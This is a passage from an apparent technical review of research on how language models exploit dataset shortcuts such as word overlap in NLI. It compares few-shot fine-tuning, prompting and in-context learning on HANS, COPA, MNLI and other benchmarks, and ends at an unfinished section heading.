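The number of supporting pairs in the training data does not explain why the MNLI model followed the overlap rule more closely. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A sample of 16 entailed pairs would therefore include one or two that support the rule. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, an MNLI sample of the same size would usually include none.

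Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words in the HANS sentences, which destroys their meaning. The MNLI model still predicted "entailment" about nine times out of ten, and they concluded that it hardly relies on meaning. That conclusion fits the SNLI model less well. Shuffling lowered its accuracy on lexical-overlap counterexamples from 57.0% to 16.7%, so word order had affected its predictions there.

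### The exception on COPA

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is a commonsense reasoning benchmark with 500 test items. Each gives a premise and two possible causes or effects. For example, a host is more likely to have cancelled a party because she was certain she had the flu than because she worried she would catch it.

Kavumba and colleagues looked for context cues by scrambling the words within each answer, which left a model little to use except associations between words. RoBERTa still chose the correct answer 78% of the time. They classed an item as having context cues if most of their models solved it with the answers scrambled.

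For cues in the answers alone, they used an existing split from *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019). Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues had trained RoBERTa on the answers without the premise, and it reached 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The 190 items that all three of their runs solved form the subset with cues, and the other 310 form the subset without.

The table gives the accuracy of prompt-based RoBERTa-large on both splits, in percent.

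| Training examples | With context cues | Without context cues | With answer-only cues | Without answer-only cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0 | 55.7 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| 16 | 81.6 | 57.9 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| 32 | 82.4 | 53.5 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| 64 | 84.4 | 53.8 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| 96 | 87.0 | 57.9 | 83.7 | 80.4 |
| 100 | 87.9 | 54.2 | 84.6 | 80.0 |

The gap for context cues is at least 23 points at every training set size. For answer-only cues, it stays below two points up to 32 examples, then widens to 4.6 points at 100. The answer-only result is the only one in which a small training set seems to protect the model.

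This may be because the cues are weak. The most widespread one in COPA is the word "a", which occurs in only one of the two answers in 21.2% of training items. That answer is correct 57.5% of the time. A sample of 32 items would therefore contain about seven such cases, with "a" in the right answer in four and in the wrong answer in three, a difference too small for any learner to detect. A training set of 100 would contain about 21 cases, split 12 to 9. This is still weak evidence, but a model can combine many such words.

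The widening gap of 4.6 points could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points with 190 and 310 items. A real effect is more likely given the result from the full training set, where Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues found that RoBERTa with a classifier head scored 91.6% on items with answer-only cues and 85.3% on the rest, a statistically significant difference.

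### Missing cues or harder items

In all these comparisons except HANS, the subset "without cues" contains the items that a cue-reading model got wrong. This is a weakness because such items may be harder for other reasons.

The context split of COPA is the most doubtful. A model that still links a cancelled party with flu when the sentence is scrambled may be using the everyday knowledge that COPA is meant to test. Programs that only count how often words occur together in large text collections have reached 71.4% on the full task. The overall averages also imply that the subset without context cues has only about 90 items, which gives a standard error of five points. The near-chance scores on that subset therefore show that RoBERTa fails where word associations don't help, which is a weaker finding than showing that it relies on a flaw in the dataset.

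The answer-only split has better support. For every training item, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues wrote a second premise that made the wrong answer the right one. Each answer was then correct once and wrong once, so no word in it could predict the label. RoBERTa trained on this balanced set scored 88.9% on the items with cues and 89.0% on those without. The items without cues were therefore not much harder in themselves, and the earlier gap of 6.3 points came largely from the training data.

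For NLI, Kavumba and colleagues built the split by training RoBERTa with a classifier head on hypotheses alone. It scored 71.9% on SNLI and 90.1% on MNLI, while guessing would score 33.3% on either. They describe these figures as the shares of items with contextless cues, but accuracy also includes lucky guesses. If a model has a usable cue for a share *s* of items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/3. An accuracy of 71.9% therefore implies that about 58% of SNLI items have such a cue.

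The MNLI figure is probably wrong. Gururangan and colleagues reached 53.9% with fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and word pairs, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 55.5% in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa, which could find cues that weaker models miss, on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI together. It scored 71.8% on SNLI, almost exactly the figure of Kavumba and colleagues, but only 62.0% on MNLI.

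RoBERTa's published accuracy on MNLI with the premise included is 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.1% reported without it. Kavumba and colleagues repeat the 90.1% in the conference version of their paper, but the most likely explanation is that the premise stayed in the input by mistake. If so, their MNLI subset "without cues" consists of the one item in ten that a fully trained RoBERTa gets wrong even when it sees both the premise and the hypothesis. Many of these items would be unusually hard or have doubtful labels, and a model trained on 48 pairs would do badly on them whether or not it used cues.

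This undermines one of their main results. The prompt-based model trained on MNLI scored 69.5% on items with contextless cues and 38.6% on items without them, but that 30.9-point gap would then not be evidence of cue use. The corresponding SNLI gap, 82.2% against 67.1%, depends on a baseline that agrees with others. The HANS and COPA results don't depend on the MNLI split.

Even a sound hypothesis-only baseline doesn't cleanly separate items with cues from items without them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves items in which "no" mostly accompanies the other two labels. Some items classed as having no cues therefore contain one that points to the wrong answer. Others have cues that the baseline can't detect. When Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added the last noun of the premise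 to the hypothesis, BERT solved 15% of the SNLI items it had failed from the hypothesis alone.

A more direct test is to change the premise and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 300 SNLI items that a simple or hypothesis-only model had solved and edited each premise so that the correct label changed. RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI gave the new label in about 73% of cases. Its lowest rate was 42%, for neutral pairs that became entailments. A model can therefore learn from data full of cues and still use the premise much of the time. The study did not test few-shot models, which have had far less opportunity to learn to use the premise.

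To remove the cues themselves, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted whole classes of words from test items and gave the items to eight large language models without fine-tuning. With all nouns deleted, the seven models that answer without first reasoning kept 36–70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI. They kept only 14–29% on ANLI, the dataset from *Adversarial NLI*, whose writers had to fool a model. The three models that held up best on MNLI generally lost less accuracy on items solvable from the hypothesis alone than on other items, but they lost more on those items when the deleted words were function words, which carry many of the cues. All eight models showed a similar pattern on newly written items that they can't have seen in training. A small fine-tuning set therefore can't protect a model from cues it already responds to.

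### Irrelevant and misleading templates

The prompt might still be a safeguard if its wording steers the model towards the intended task. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested for this effect in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 templates for RTE, an NLI dataset with two labels, and fine-tuned models with 235 million to 11 billion parameters on up to 256 examples.

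An instructive template asks whether the hypothesis is true, in words such as "Are we justified in saying that". A misleading one asks about something else, such as whether the premise can be paraphrased as the hypothesis or whether the text is sports news. An irrelevant template puts an unrelated sentence between the premise and the hypothesis, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for stock. A null template adds no words.

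Models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Six of the seven fine-tuned models did significantly worse with at least one kind of misleading template, but which kind followed no consistent pattern. Models generally did much worse with null templates. The irrelevant templates contained quotation marks and a question mark, and removing these substantially lowered the accuracy of two of the three models tested. Part of a template's benefit therefore seems to come from its form.

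The answer words mattered much more than the template. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, the smallest model, by 22.2 points. A misleading template with "yes" and "no" often did far better than a sensible one with "cat" and "dog". On film reviews, Gao, Fisch and Chen found that using "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy by only about a point, so the importance of meaningful answer words depends on the task.

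This may not show a failure to understand instructions. During fine-tuning, every label rewards the model for doing NLI, so a good learner should come to ignore a template that describes another task. People ignore irrelevant text too. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar prompts to crowd workers and to models without any training examples. With one irrelevant sentence about Middle English, people scored 79% on NLI and four models scored between 67% and 83%. But when the instructions were misleading, people did the task they were asked to do, while most of the models tended to do NLI anyway. GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern, though its results varied widely between prompts.

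For robustness, whether the template's meaning changed what the models learned matters more than whether they understood the template. If a sentence about soup stock works as well as a description of entailment, the description is probably not what keeps a model on the intended task. This evidence is indirect, because two models with equal accuracy on RTE could still rely on superficial cues to different degrees.

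Asking the model to explain its answer may do more than rewording the question. In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) trained models to give a label followed by a reason. When they trained the 11-billion-parameter model T0 on 20,000 SNLI hypotheses without the premises, it reached 63.7% accuracy with labels only and 33.1%, or chance, with explanations. They infer that explanations stop the model from learning superficial cues. But the explanations often refer to the premise, so a model that never sees it may simply fail to learn the task. The training set was also far larger than a few-shot setting allows. Results on HANS were mixed. In separate training runs on SNLI and ANLI data, explanations raised T0's accuracy on the constituent part of HANS from 24.3% to 53.9% but lowered that of T5-3B, a smaller model, from 38.6% to 17.1%.

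## Fine-tuning and in-context learning compared at equal model size

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't damage what the model learned in pretraining. By 2023 two groups had concluded that in-context learning also generalises better than fine-tuning to data unlike the labelled examples. Mosbach and colleagues objected that both groups had compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones.

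Si and colleagues compared GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, with RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on full datasets. GPT-3 scored almost as well on the challenge set HANS (75.3%) as on MNLI (77.6%). But it has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, so either the size or the method could explain the result. Awadalla and colleagues found in-context learning more robust for question answering. They also reported that size made little difference to fine-tuned models, but the largest they fine-tuned had 1.5 billion parameters. They may also have undertrained these models. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that the training lasted only two to five epochs.

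### Seven sizes of one model

To separate the effects of method and model size, Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. These are left-to-right models that share the same pretraining data. Each method received 16 labelled examples in total, or eight per class, which is half the K = 16 used in most few-shot studies. They kept the number low because in-context examples must fit in OPT's 2,048-token context, and 32 examples from RTE already exceed it. They repeated each experiment with ten random samples of examples.

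To test out-of-distribution performance, Mosbach and colleagues used the lexical-overlap part of HANS for models that learned from RTE or MNLI, and PAWS-QQP for models that learned to identify paraphrases from QQP. They removed the neutral pairs from MNLI so that it had two labels, like RTE and HANS. The answer words were mostly "Yes" and "No".

Mosbach and colleagues tried three in-context learning templates on NLI and two on QQP. For fine-tuning, they used the simplest one, which only adds a question mark after the two sentences. They fine-tuned for 40 epochs, saved checkpoints of the model during training, and compared several ways of choosing which checkpoint to test.

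The table shows fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points, averaged over the ten samples. "In-domain choice" refers to results from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on ordinary RTE or MNLI data, and "OOD choice" to results from the one with the best accuracy on HANS itself.

| Model size | RTE, in-domain choice | RTE, OOD choice | MNLI, in-domain choice | MNLI, OOD choice |
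|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The two methods were within two points of each other at the two smallest sizes. With the in-domain choice, fine-tuning was clearly ahead at 6.7B and 13B and about level with in-context learning at 30B. In-context learning had no real advantage at any size.

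The same experiment can reproduce the older finding if the models compared differ in size. The 30B model with in-context learning beat the fine-tuned 350M model, which is about as big as RoBERTa-large, by nine points after RTE and seven after MNLI. In-context learning had looked more robust because earlier work made this kind of comparison.

Fine-tuning's lead at 6.7B and 13B reflects weak in-context learning at those sizes more than strong fine-tuning. The prompted 30B model averaged 60.5% on HANS with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. Combining these averages with the differences between models gives roughly 50–53% for in-context learning at 6.7B and 13B, which is close to chance. The fine-tuned models of those sizes reached about 60–64%. A model would score 62.5% if it accepted every pair that supports the overlap heuristic and correctly rejected only a quarter of the counterexamples,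 so the fine-tuned models are still far from robust.

Results also varied widely around the averages. With MNLI examples, the prompted 30B model generalised well to HANS in only four of its ten runs, and its best run reached 72.3%. Only the 30B model benefited from templates that state the question explicitly, and adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help.

Repeating the comparison with Pythia, another family of models trained on identical data, gave similar results for RTE. With the in-domain choice, the two methods tied at 2.8B, and fine-tuning led by eight points at 6.9B and six at 12B.

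The 16-example results in Mosbach et al. don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning on both in-domain and OOD data at 30B parameters. When models were selected by in-domain performance, the 30B model fine-tuned on MNLI matched in-context learning on HANS but was six points behind on MNLI. When they were selected by OOD performance, it was ten points ahead on HANS and ten behind on MNLI. A fairer reading is that neither method wins at this size, and that the fine-tuned model loses less accuracy from MNLI to HANS because its MNLI accuracy is lower to begin with.

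### The failure on paraphrases

The QQP experiment can't be used to compare the methods because neither learned the task. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat the 63.2% accuracy of always giving the more common answer. In-context learning with the 30B model averaged 42.0% on QQP and 49.8% on PAWS-QQP, whereas GPT-3 had scored 83.5% and 73.7%. GPT-3's PAWS-QQP score is itself only 1.9 points above the 71.8% accuracy of always answering "not duplicate".

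Mosbach and colleagues suspect that OPT is too small, but the label mapping may be another reason. They describe mapping "Yes" to "not duplicate" and "No" to "duplicate", although one of the templates has the model answer whether both questions ask the same thing. This could be a slip in the text. If the experiments used that mapping, the models had to learn from 16 examples to give the opposite of the natural answer, and an average well below 50% would be unsurprising.

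### Choosing a checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the best HANS score greatly improved fine-tuning's results. For the 2.7B model fine-tuned on RTE, it increased the lead over in-context learning from 3 points to 11, and seven of the ten runs did at least as well on HANS as on RTE. When checkpoints were chosen by in-domain performance, only the largest models did well on HANS. Taking the last checkpoint often worked for models fine-tuned on RTE but typically failed for those fine-tuned on MNLI.

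The inflation comes from real differences between checkpoints, not from noise in the test. The lexical-overlap part of HANS has 10,000 pairs, so the standard error of a score is only about half a point. Some checkpoints do much better on HANS than their neighbours because a model's behaviour can change abruptly during fine-tuning. In some runs of the 13B model, accuracy on HANS changed dramatically after about 75 steps. Ordinary validation data often don't show which checkpoints do well on HANS, and a user without HANS-like data has no other way to tell. In-context learning has no checkpoints to choose from, so its scores aren't inflated in this way.

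Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with a large OOD test set would do better to train on it, so they checked how few OOD examples are enough to choose a checkpoint. They fine-tuned the 13B model on three different samples of 128 examples and tracked its accuracy on 50 randomly chosen HANS pairs. The correlation with accuracy on all the pairs was 0.99, and the 50 pairs were enough to distinguish checkpoints that generalised from those that did not.

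How useful this result is depends on how much the checkpoints differ. With 50 examples, the standard error is about seven points when accuracy is near 50%. A sample of this size easily distinguishes a model at 50% from one at 80%, but not one at 60% from one at 65%. The sample also has to come from the right distribution, and someone who can collect 50 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic already knows that the heuristic is a problem. Fifty labelled examples is also about three times the 16 used to train the models in the main experiment.

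### More examples, classifier heads and LoRA

Fine-tuning can use all the available examples, so Mosbach and colleagues also trained on up to 128. The smallest models improved on ordinary data but still did poorly on HANS. The larger ones improved on both, regardless of how the checkpoint was chosen. By contrast, Utama and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large's HANS score fell as the training set grew. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. This is plausible, since their smallest models behaved much like RoBERTa, but the experiments also differ in the type of model and the treatment of neutral pairs.

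One experiment compared three kinds of fine-tuning on 16 RTE examples: a classifier head, prompt-based fine-tuning of all the weights, and prompt-based fine-tuning with LoRA. All three did better on RTE and HANS with larger models. Using a prompt gave better results overall than the classifier head. LoRA performed very close to full fine-tuning, so training only a small set of added weights brought no obvious gain in robustness. The checkpoints were chosen by their out-of-distribution performance, so the results show what each kind of fine-tuning can reach rather than what a user would normally get.

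### New facts and their consequences

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also compared both methods on the same model and found in-context learning more flexible. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash new information, either through fine-tuning or by placing the training documents in the prompt, and then tested it on statements that follow from that information but don't appear in it. They didn't test whether a model avoids a shortcut.

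One of the tests builds on the reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues described, in which a model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A. The other datasets consist of made-up words, so the model can't have learned any of the answers in pretraining.

| Training data | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities, some only with the name before the description | Picking the name that fits a description | In-context learning near 100%, fine-tuning near zero |
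| 100 comparisons, each repeated ten times, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Choosing between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite | In-context learning ahead by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Choosing the valid conclusion, "All troff are yomp" | In-context learning far ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
| 2,200 short articles on 110 categories of animals and objects | Reversals, syllogisms and inferences about categories with only one stated fact | In-context learning moderately ahead, with almost no gain on the one-fact categories |

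The near-zero score on celebrities exaggerates how little fine-tuning taught the model. The test offers four names, so random guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored far below that because it always preferred names that had followed a description in training, whatever the description was. This bias could hide some knowledge of the right name.

A follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), removed most of this handicap. It fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on similar data and also trained the model to produce random names from the dataset, so that every name had some chance of appearing as an answer. It then asked for the name outright instead of offering a choice. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed, even with 16 attempts per question. The reversal failure is therefore real, although the original test made the model's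 performance look worse than guessing.

Fine-tuning did better when the training data contained other clues to the answer. In the articles on animals and objects, a model that has to infer "eagles are a type of bird" from "birds include eagles" might also have read that eagles have wings. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such associations explain why fine-tuning alone scored above chance on reversals from these articles.

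The advantage of in-context learning also depended on the model and the words used. With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, in-context learning's accuracy fell considerably.

### Whether the two results conflict

The results of Mosbach and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues are compatible because their tests differ in where the model finds the necessary information. In an NLI test, the premise and hypothesis are in the input with both methods, and the model uses the labelled examples only to learn what to do with that input. In the celebrity test, the prompted model has the relevant sentence in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model has to retrieve the information from its weights. Ghosh and colleagues compare the two methods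 to an open-book and a closed-book exam, a comparison that fits the celebrity test much better than it fits HANS.

Further results from Chaudhry and colleagues support this explanation. They used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to reason at length before answering, which lets it write out facts from its weights and then work with them as text. This brought its accuracy on syllogisms close to that of in-context learning but helped much less on pure reversals, where accuracy stayed well below that of in-context learning. On reversals, the model would list one celebrity after another, recall each description in the direction it had learned, and stop when one matched. This works only if the model lists the right name and recalls its description correctly.

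Another remedy is to add the consequences of the training documents to the fine-tuning data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the documents, and fine-tuning on the expanded data often matched or exceeded in-context learning. But in the follow-up, the benefit did not carry over to a second set of facts whose consequences had not been written out, so a model that has seen many reversals in training still doesn't reverse new facts by itself.

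One of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments is closer to ordinary few-shot classification, because the test input contains everything the model needs except the rule. They invented an operation on formulas that resembles taking a derivative, and showed the model examples of formulas before and after the operation. In-context learning was generally better with few examples, and fine-tuning improved steadily as the number grew. This experiment, which they call preliminary, disagrees with the OPT results, where fine-tuning on 16 examples did at least as well as in-context learning, but Gemini 1.5 Flash is much better at in-context learning than OPT. In-context learning also improved relative to fine-tuning between OPT 13B and 30B, and between the two sizes of Gemini. Fine-tuning may therefore have led in the OPT experiment because those models were not yet good at learning from a prompt.

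### Comparisons from 2026 with matched data

Two experiments from 2026 matched the training data as well as the model. Neither used a challenge set such as HANS.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that natural-language datasets are a poor basis for the comparison, because models may have seen them in pretraining and because the distance between two datasets can't be measured exactly. They instead used artificial languages, in which a small grammar generates strings of digits. Each of 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, learned from up to 1,024 of these strings. The researchers then changed a single symbol in valid strings to break the grammar, and checked whether the model gave valid strings a higher probability than broken ones.

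Fine-tuning was better than in-context learning for most models, and with about 512 strings every fine-tuned model was nearly perfect. In-context learning results varied far more between models. With 32 strings, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B did well, while Llama-3.1-8B was close to guessing, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones of the same family. In-context learning was also sensitive to the choice of symbols. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it did worst when the same grammar used tokens that had rarely occurred in pretraining, which agrees with the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw with nonsense names.

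The two methods performed equally on OOD languages, but this result has little bearing on shortcuts. Ghosh and colleagues made each new language by changing one to five grammar rules, which also changed the right answers. Even a model that had learned the first language perfectly could not have known the new rules. Both methods did well only on the language with one changed rule. HANS, by contrast, keeps the same meaning of entailment as MNLI and changes only how useful word overlap is.

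When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on both the genres of text it had trained on and others. They take this as a sign that the line between text like the training data and other text is blurry in natural language. They also fault Mosbach and colleagues for using a measure that isn't comparable across fine-tuning and in-context learning. That criticism applies to raw probabilities, which depend on the prompt and the weights, but it is weak against the OPT experiment, because Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct when the right answer word was more probable than the wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues used a very similar test on MNLI.

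Fine-tuning and in-context learning can reach the same accuracy without learning the same thing. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of numbers below 100, each with one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the labels, and the model had to infer where that line was. The model saw the same examples in the same order under both methods, then labelled all 10,000 possible pairs.

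Accuracy rose at similar speeds with both methods, but the mistakes differed. In-context learning biased the line towards the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. It also tended to give a pair the label of an earlier example that shared one of its numbers. Fine-tuning did best on the same positions of the line, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker. Confavreux and colleagues attribute the stronger bias of in-context learning to patterns learned in pretraining. If they are right, in-context learning preserves the model's existing shortcuts as well as its knowledge because it leaves the weights unchanged.

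With in-context learning, the model also learned a shortcut from the order of the examples. When the two labels strictly alternated in the prompt, the model continued the alternation and ignored the numbers, giving the first label to every new pair, including pairs whose correct label was in the prompt. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

By the middle layers, fine-tuning had made the vectors for different inputs cluster by label, while in-context learning kept more of the differences between inputs. LoRA produced less clustering, but was still much closer to full fine-tuning than to in-context learning. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that discarding information that doesn't help predict the label could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises poorly. Their evidence is only correlational, because they did not alter the vectors to see whether the model's errors changed.

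## Natural changes of dataset and models that need less training data

NLI training sets contain many regularities besides word overlap, and most of them have no challenge set. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" is a strong sign of contradiction. A model that learns this will make mistakes on NLI data from a source where "cat" doesn't predict the label, but a model can't learn the rule if the word never appears in its fine-tuning data. If the same holds for a dataset's other quirks, models fine-tuned on fewer examples should transfer better to new data.

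Results from image classification give some support to this idea. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, have consistent accuracy across image sources when used zero-shot. Fine-tuning on one dataset often reduces that consistency. Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models recovered much of it and raised accuracy on five altered versions of the ImageNet test by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods.

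Liu and colleagues tested the idea on text. They call one model more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer labelled examples to reach the same accuracy on in-distribution data (data like its training data). If a model picks up more quirks of its training data with every example, the more sample-efficient of two models with equal in-distribution accuracy should do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

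### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Liu and colleagues interpolated between results from training sets of different sizes to compare models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Suppose 1,000 MNLI examples give 60% accuracy on MNLI and 52% on SNLI, and 3,000 examples give 70% and 62%. The estimated SNLI accuracy at 65% on MNLI is then 57%. Repeating this between neighbouring sizes produces a curve of OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, which shows effective robustness. A separate curve of in-distribution accuracy against the number of examples shows sample efficiency.

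An example from Liu and colleagues shows how to read the curves. BERT-base needs 50,000 MNLI examples to reach 79% accuracy on MNLI, while BERT-large needs only 10,000, so BERT-large is far more sample-efficient. The other plot, which has MNLI accuracy on its horizontal axis, shows how robust each model is. At 79%, the two models have roughly the same SNLI accuracy, so BERT-large's greater sample efficiency did not make it more robust.

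They also retuned the learning rate and batch size for every subset size and kept the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy. This avoids the inflated scores that Mosbach and colleagues got by choosing checkpoints based on HANS results.

The experiments used 14 datasets in three tasks:

| Task | Training data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | MNLI or SNLI | The other of the two, and MedNLI (clinical text) |
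| Sentiment | IMDb or SST-2 | The other of the two, and Amazon reviews of films and television |
| Question answering | SQuAD or NaturalQuestions | NaturalQuestions (for SQuAD models), TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical text), and four sets of SQuAD-style questions on new Wikipedia articles, news, product reviews and Reddit posts |

HANS, which appears only in the appendix of the 2023 conference version, makes a fifteenth.

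Liu and colleagues varied one factor at a time. They replaced the classifier head with a prompt, compared five sizes of BERT from 2 to 24 layers, and compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Prompting, larger models and more pretraining data all improved sample efficiency, although prompting did so only with little training data. The table shows how effective robustness changed, averaged over the OOD test sets for each task.

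| Change | NLI | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instead of classifier head | Better with little data | Better with little data | Not tested |
| Larger model | Unchanged | Better | Unchanged |
| More pretraining data | Better | Better | Unchanged |

The results behind these averages vary a lot. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues judged each of 23 pairs of training and test sets separately. The more sample-efficient model was also more robust in 28 of 75 comparisons, equally robust in 32 and less robust in 15. These comparisons reuse the same few datasets, so they are not independent, but they are enough to rule out a general rule that more sample-efficient models are more robust.

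The 2022 version also varied the source of the pretraining text, and the results suggest why there is no general rule. SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers, needed slightly more examples than ordinary BERT to learn SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, but it was much more robust when tested on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. Pretraining on text that resembles the training set reduces the number of examples a model needs, while pretraining on text that resembles the test set helps it after the change of dataset. When the training and test sets come from very different sources, a model can have one advantage without the other. Whether a more sample-efficient model is also more robust therefore depends on what made it more efficient.

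### The prompt's advantage and where it ends

Liu and colleagues compared BERT-base with a classifier head, BERT-base with prompt-based fine-tuning, and two models used zero-shot, BERT-base and a version of GPT-3. With little data, prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust on average than the classifier head in both NLI and sentiment analysis. This advantage shrank as the training set grew and disappeared at about 1,000 examples for NLI (about 330 per class) and 130 for sentiment (65 per class). The usual few-shot setting of K = 16 examples per class is well within the range where prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust.

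The limit for sentiment may depend on the model. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from one of five sentiment datasets at a time and tested it on the other four. They still found the prompt about two points better on average.

Even with little data, the prompt did not improve robustness on every test set. When BERT-base was trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, the prompt reduced the number of examples it needed but left robustness unchanged. One likely reason is that crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both datasets under similar instructions. Relying on a quirk that both datasets share does not lower a model's accuracy when it moves from one to the other, so a model that has not learned the quirk has no advantage.

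The zero-shot results fit the hypothesis less well. If quirks learned from labelled examples were the main cause of lost accuracy on new data, zero-shot models should lie above the curve for prompt-based fine-tuning. On average they lay on or below it. A BERT model fine-tuned on a small number of MNLI examples thus did at least as well on other NLI datasets as one would expect from a zero-shot model with the same MNLI accuracy. This evidence is weak, because each zero-shot model supplies only one point on the plot, and GPT-3 differs from the fine-tuned BERT models in size and pretraining as well as in training examples.

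### The HANS curve

Liu and colleagues trained models on SNLI and found that the prompt improved sample efficiency with fewer than 500 examples but had almost no effect on performance on HANS. BERT-base reached about 68% on SNLI with 192 examples and a prompt, or with 500 examples and a classifier head, and both models were near chance on HANS. Zero-shot prompting scored significantly higher on HANS, though its SNLI accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

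Their explanation, which reverses the original hypothesis, is that the prompt-based model learns SNLI from fewer examples because it also learns the inference heuristics from fewer examples. An efficient learner would first find a heuristic that gives the right label on much of the training data. Word overlap is common enough to learn from a few dozen pairs, while rare patterns, such as the link between cats and contradiction, need many examples.

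The separate scores that Rajaee and colleagues reported for few-shot BERT suggest this explanation is right for that model, although an overall score near chance can't confirm it. The explanation may be too strong for better models, since the RoBERTa-large that Kavumba and colleagues trained on 48 SNLI pairs still got nearly a third of the counterexamples right.

Results on HANS and on ordinary OOD data thus support different conclusions about zero-shot models. The overlap heuristic works on both MNLI and SNLI, so a model that relies on it loses little accuracy when moved between them. Relying on it lowers accuracy on HANS, so a model that has not yet adopted the heuristic does comparatively well there.

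### Short training texts and long test texts

Gaps in training data can also limit a model. The average SST-2 example has 20 tokens, and the average IMDb review has about 273, so a model trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb has to extrapolate to texts that are, on average, more than ten times as long. It can't rely on the opening of a review either. When Liu and colleagues read through IMDb examples, they found that the first few sentences often summarise the plot or give other background without revealing whether the reviewer liked the film.

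Larger BERT models had lower effective robustness on this pair of datasets because their accuracy improved in-distribution (SST-2) but not OOD (IMDb). They reached higher accuracy on SST-2 with fewer examples, but BERT-base and BERT-large had nearly the same accuracy on IMDb when each was trained on all of SST-2. Someone choosing between the two models for long reviews would therefore lose little or no accuracy by taking the larger one.

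Liu and colleagues did not test the length explanation directly, for instance by cutting IMDb reviews to a sentence or adding longer texts to the training set, but two of their other results fit it. In the opposite direction, from IMDb to SST-2, larger models were more sample-efficient and more robust. More pretraining data also improved robustness from IMDb to SST-2, once it reached 1 billion tokens, but made very little difference from SST-2 to IMDb. Larger models and more pretraining text do not seem to make up for a lack of long examples in fine-tuning.

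Some falls in effective robustness have a simpler cause. Models trained on IMDb do almost as well on Amazon reviews as on IMDb, so there is little room for improvement. BERT-large scored as less robust than smaller models here because its accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off before its accuracy on IMDb did.

### Question answering with 350 models

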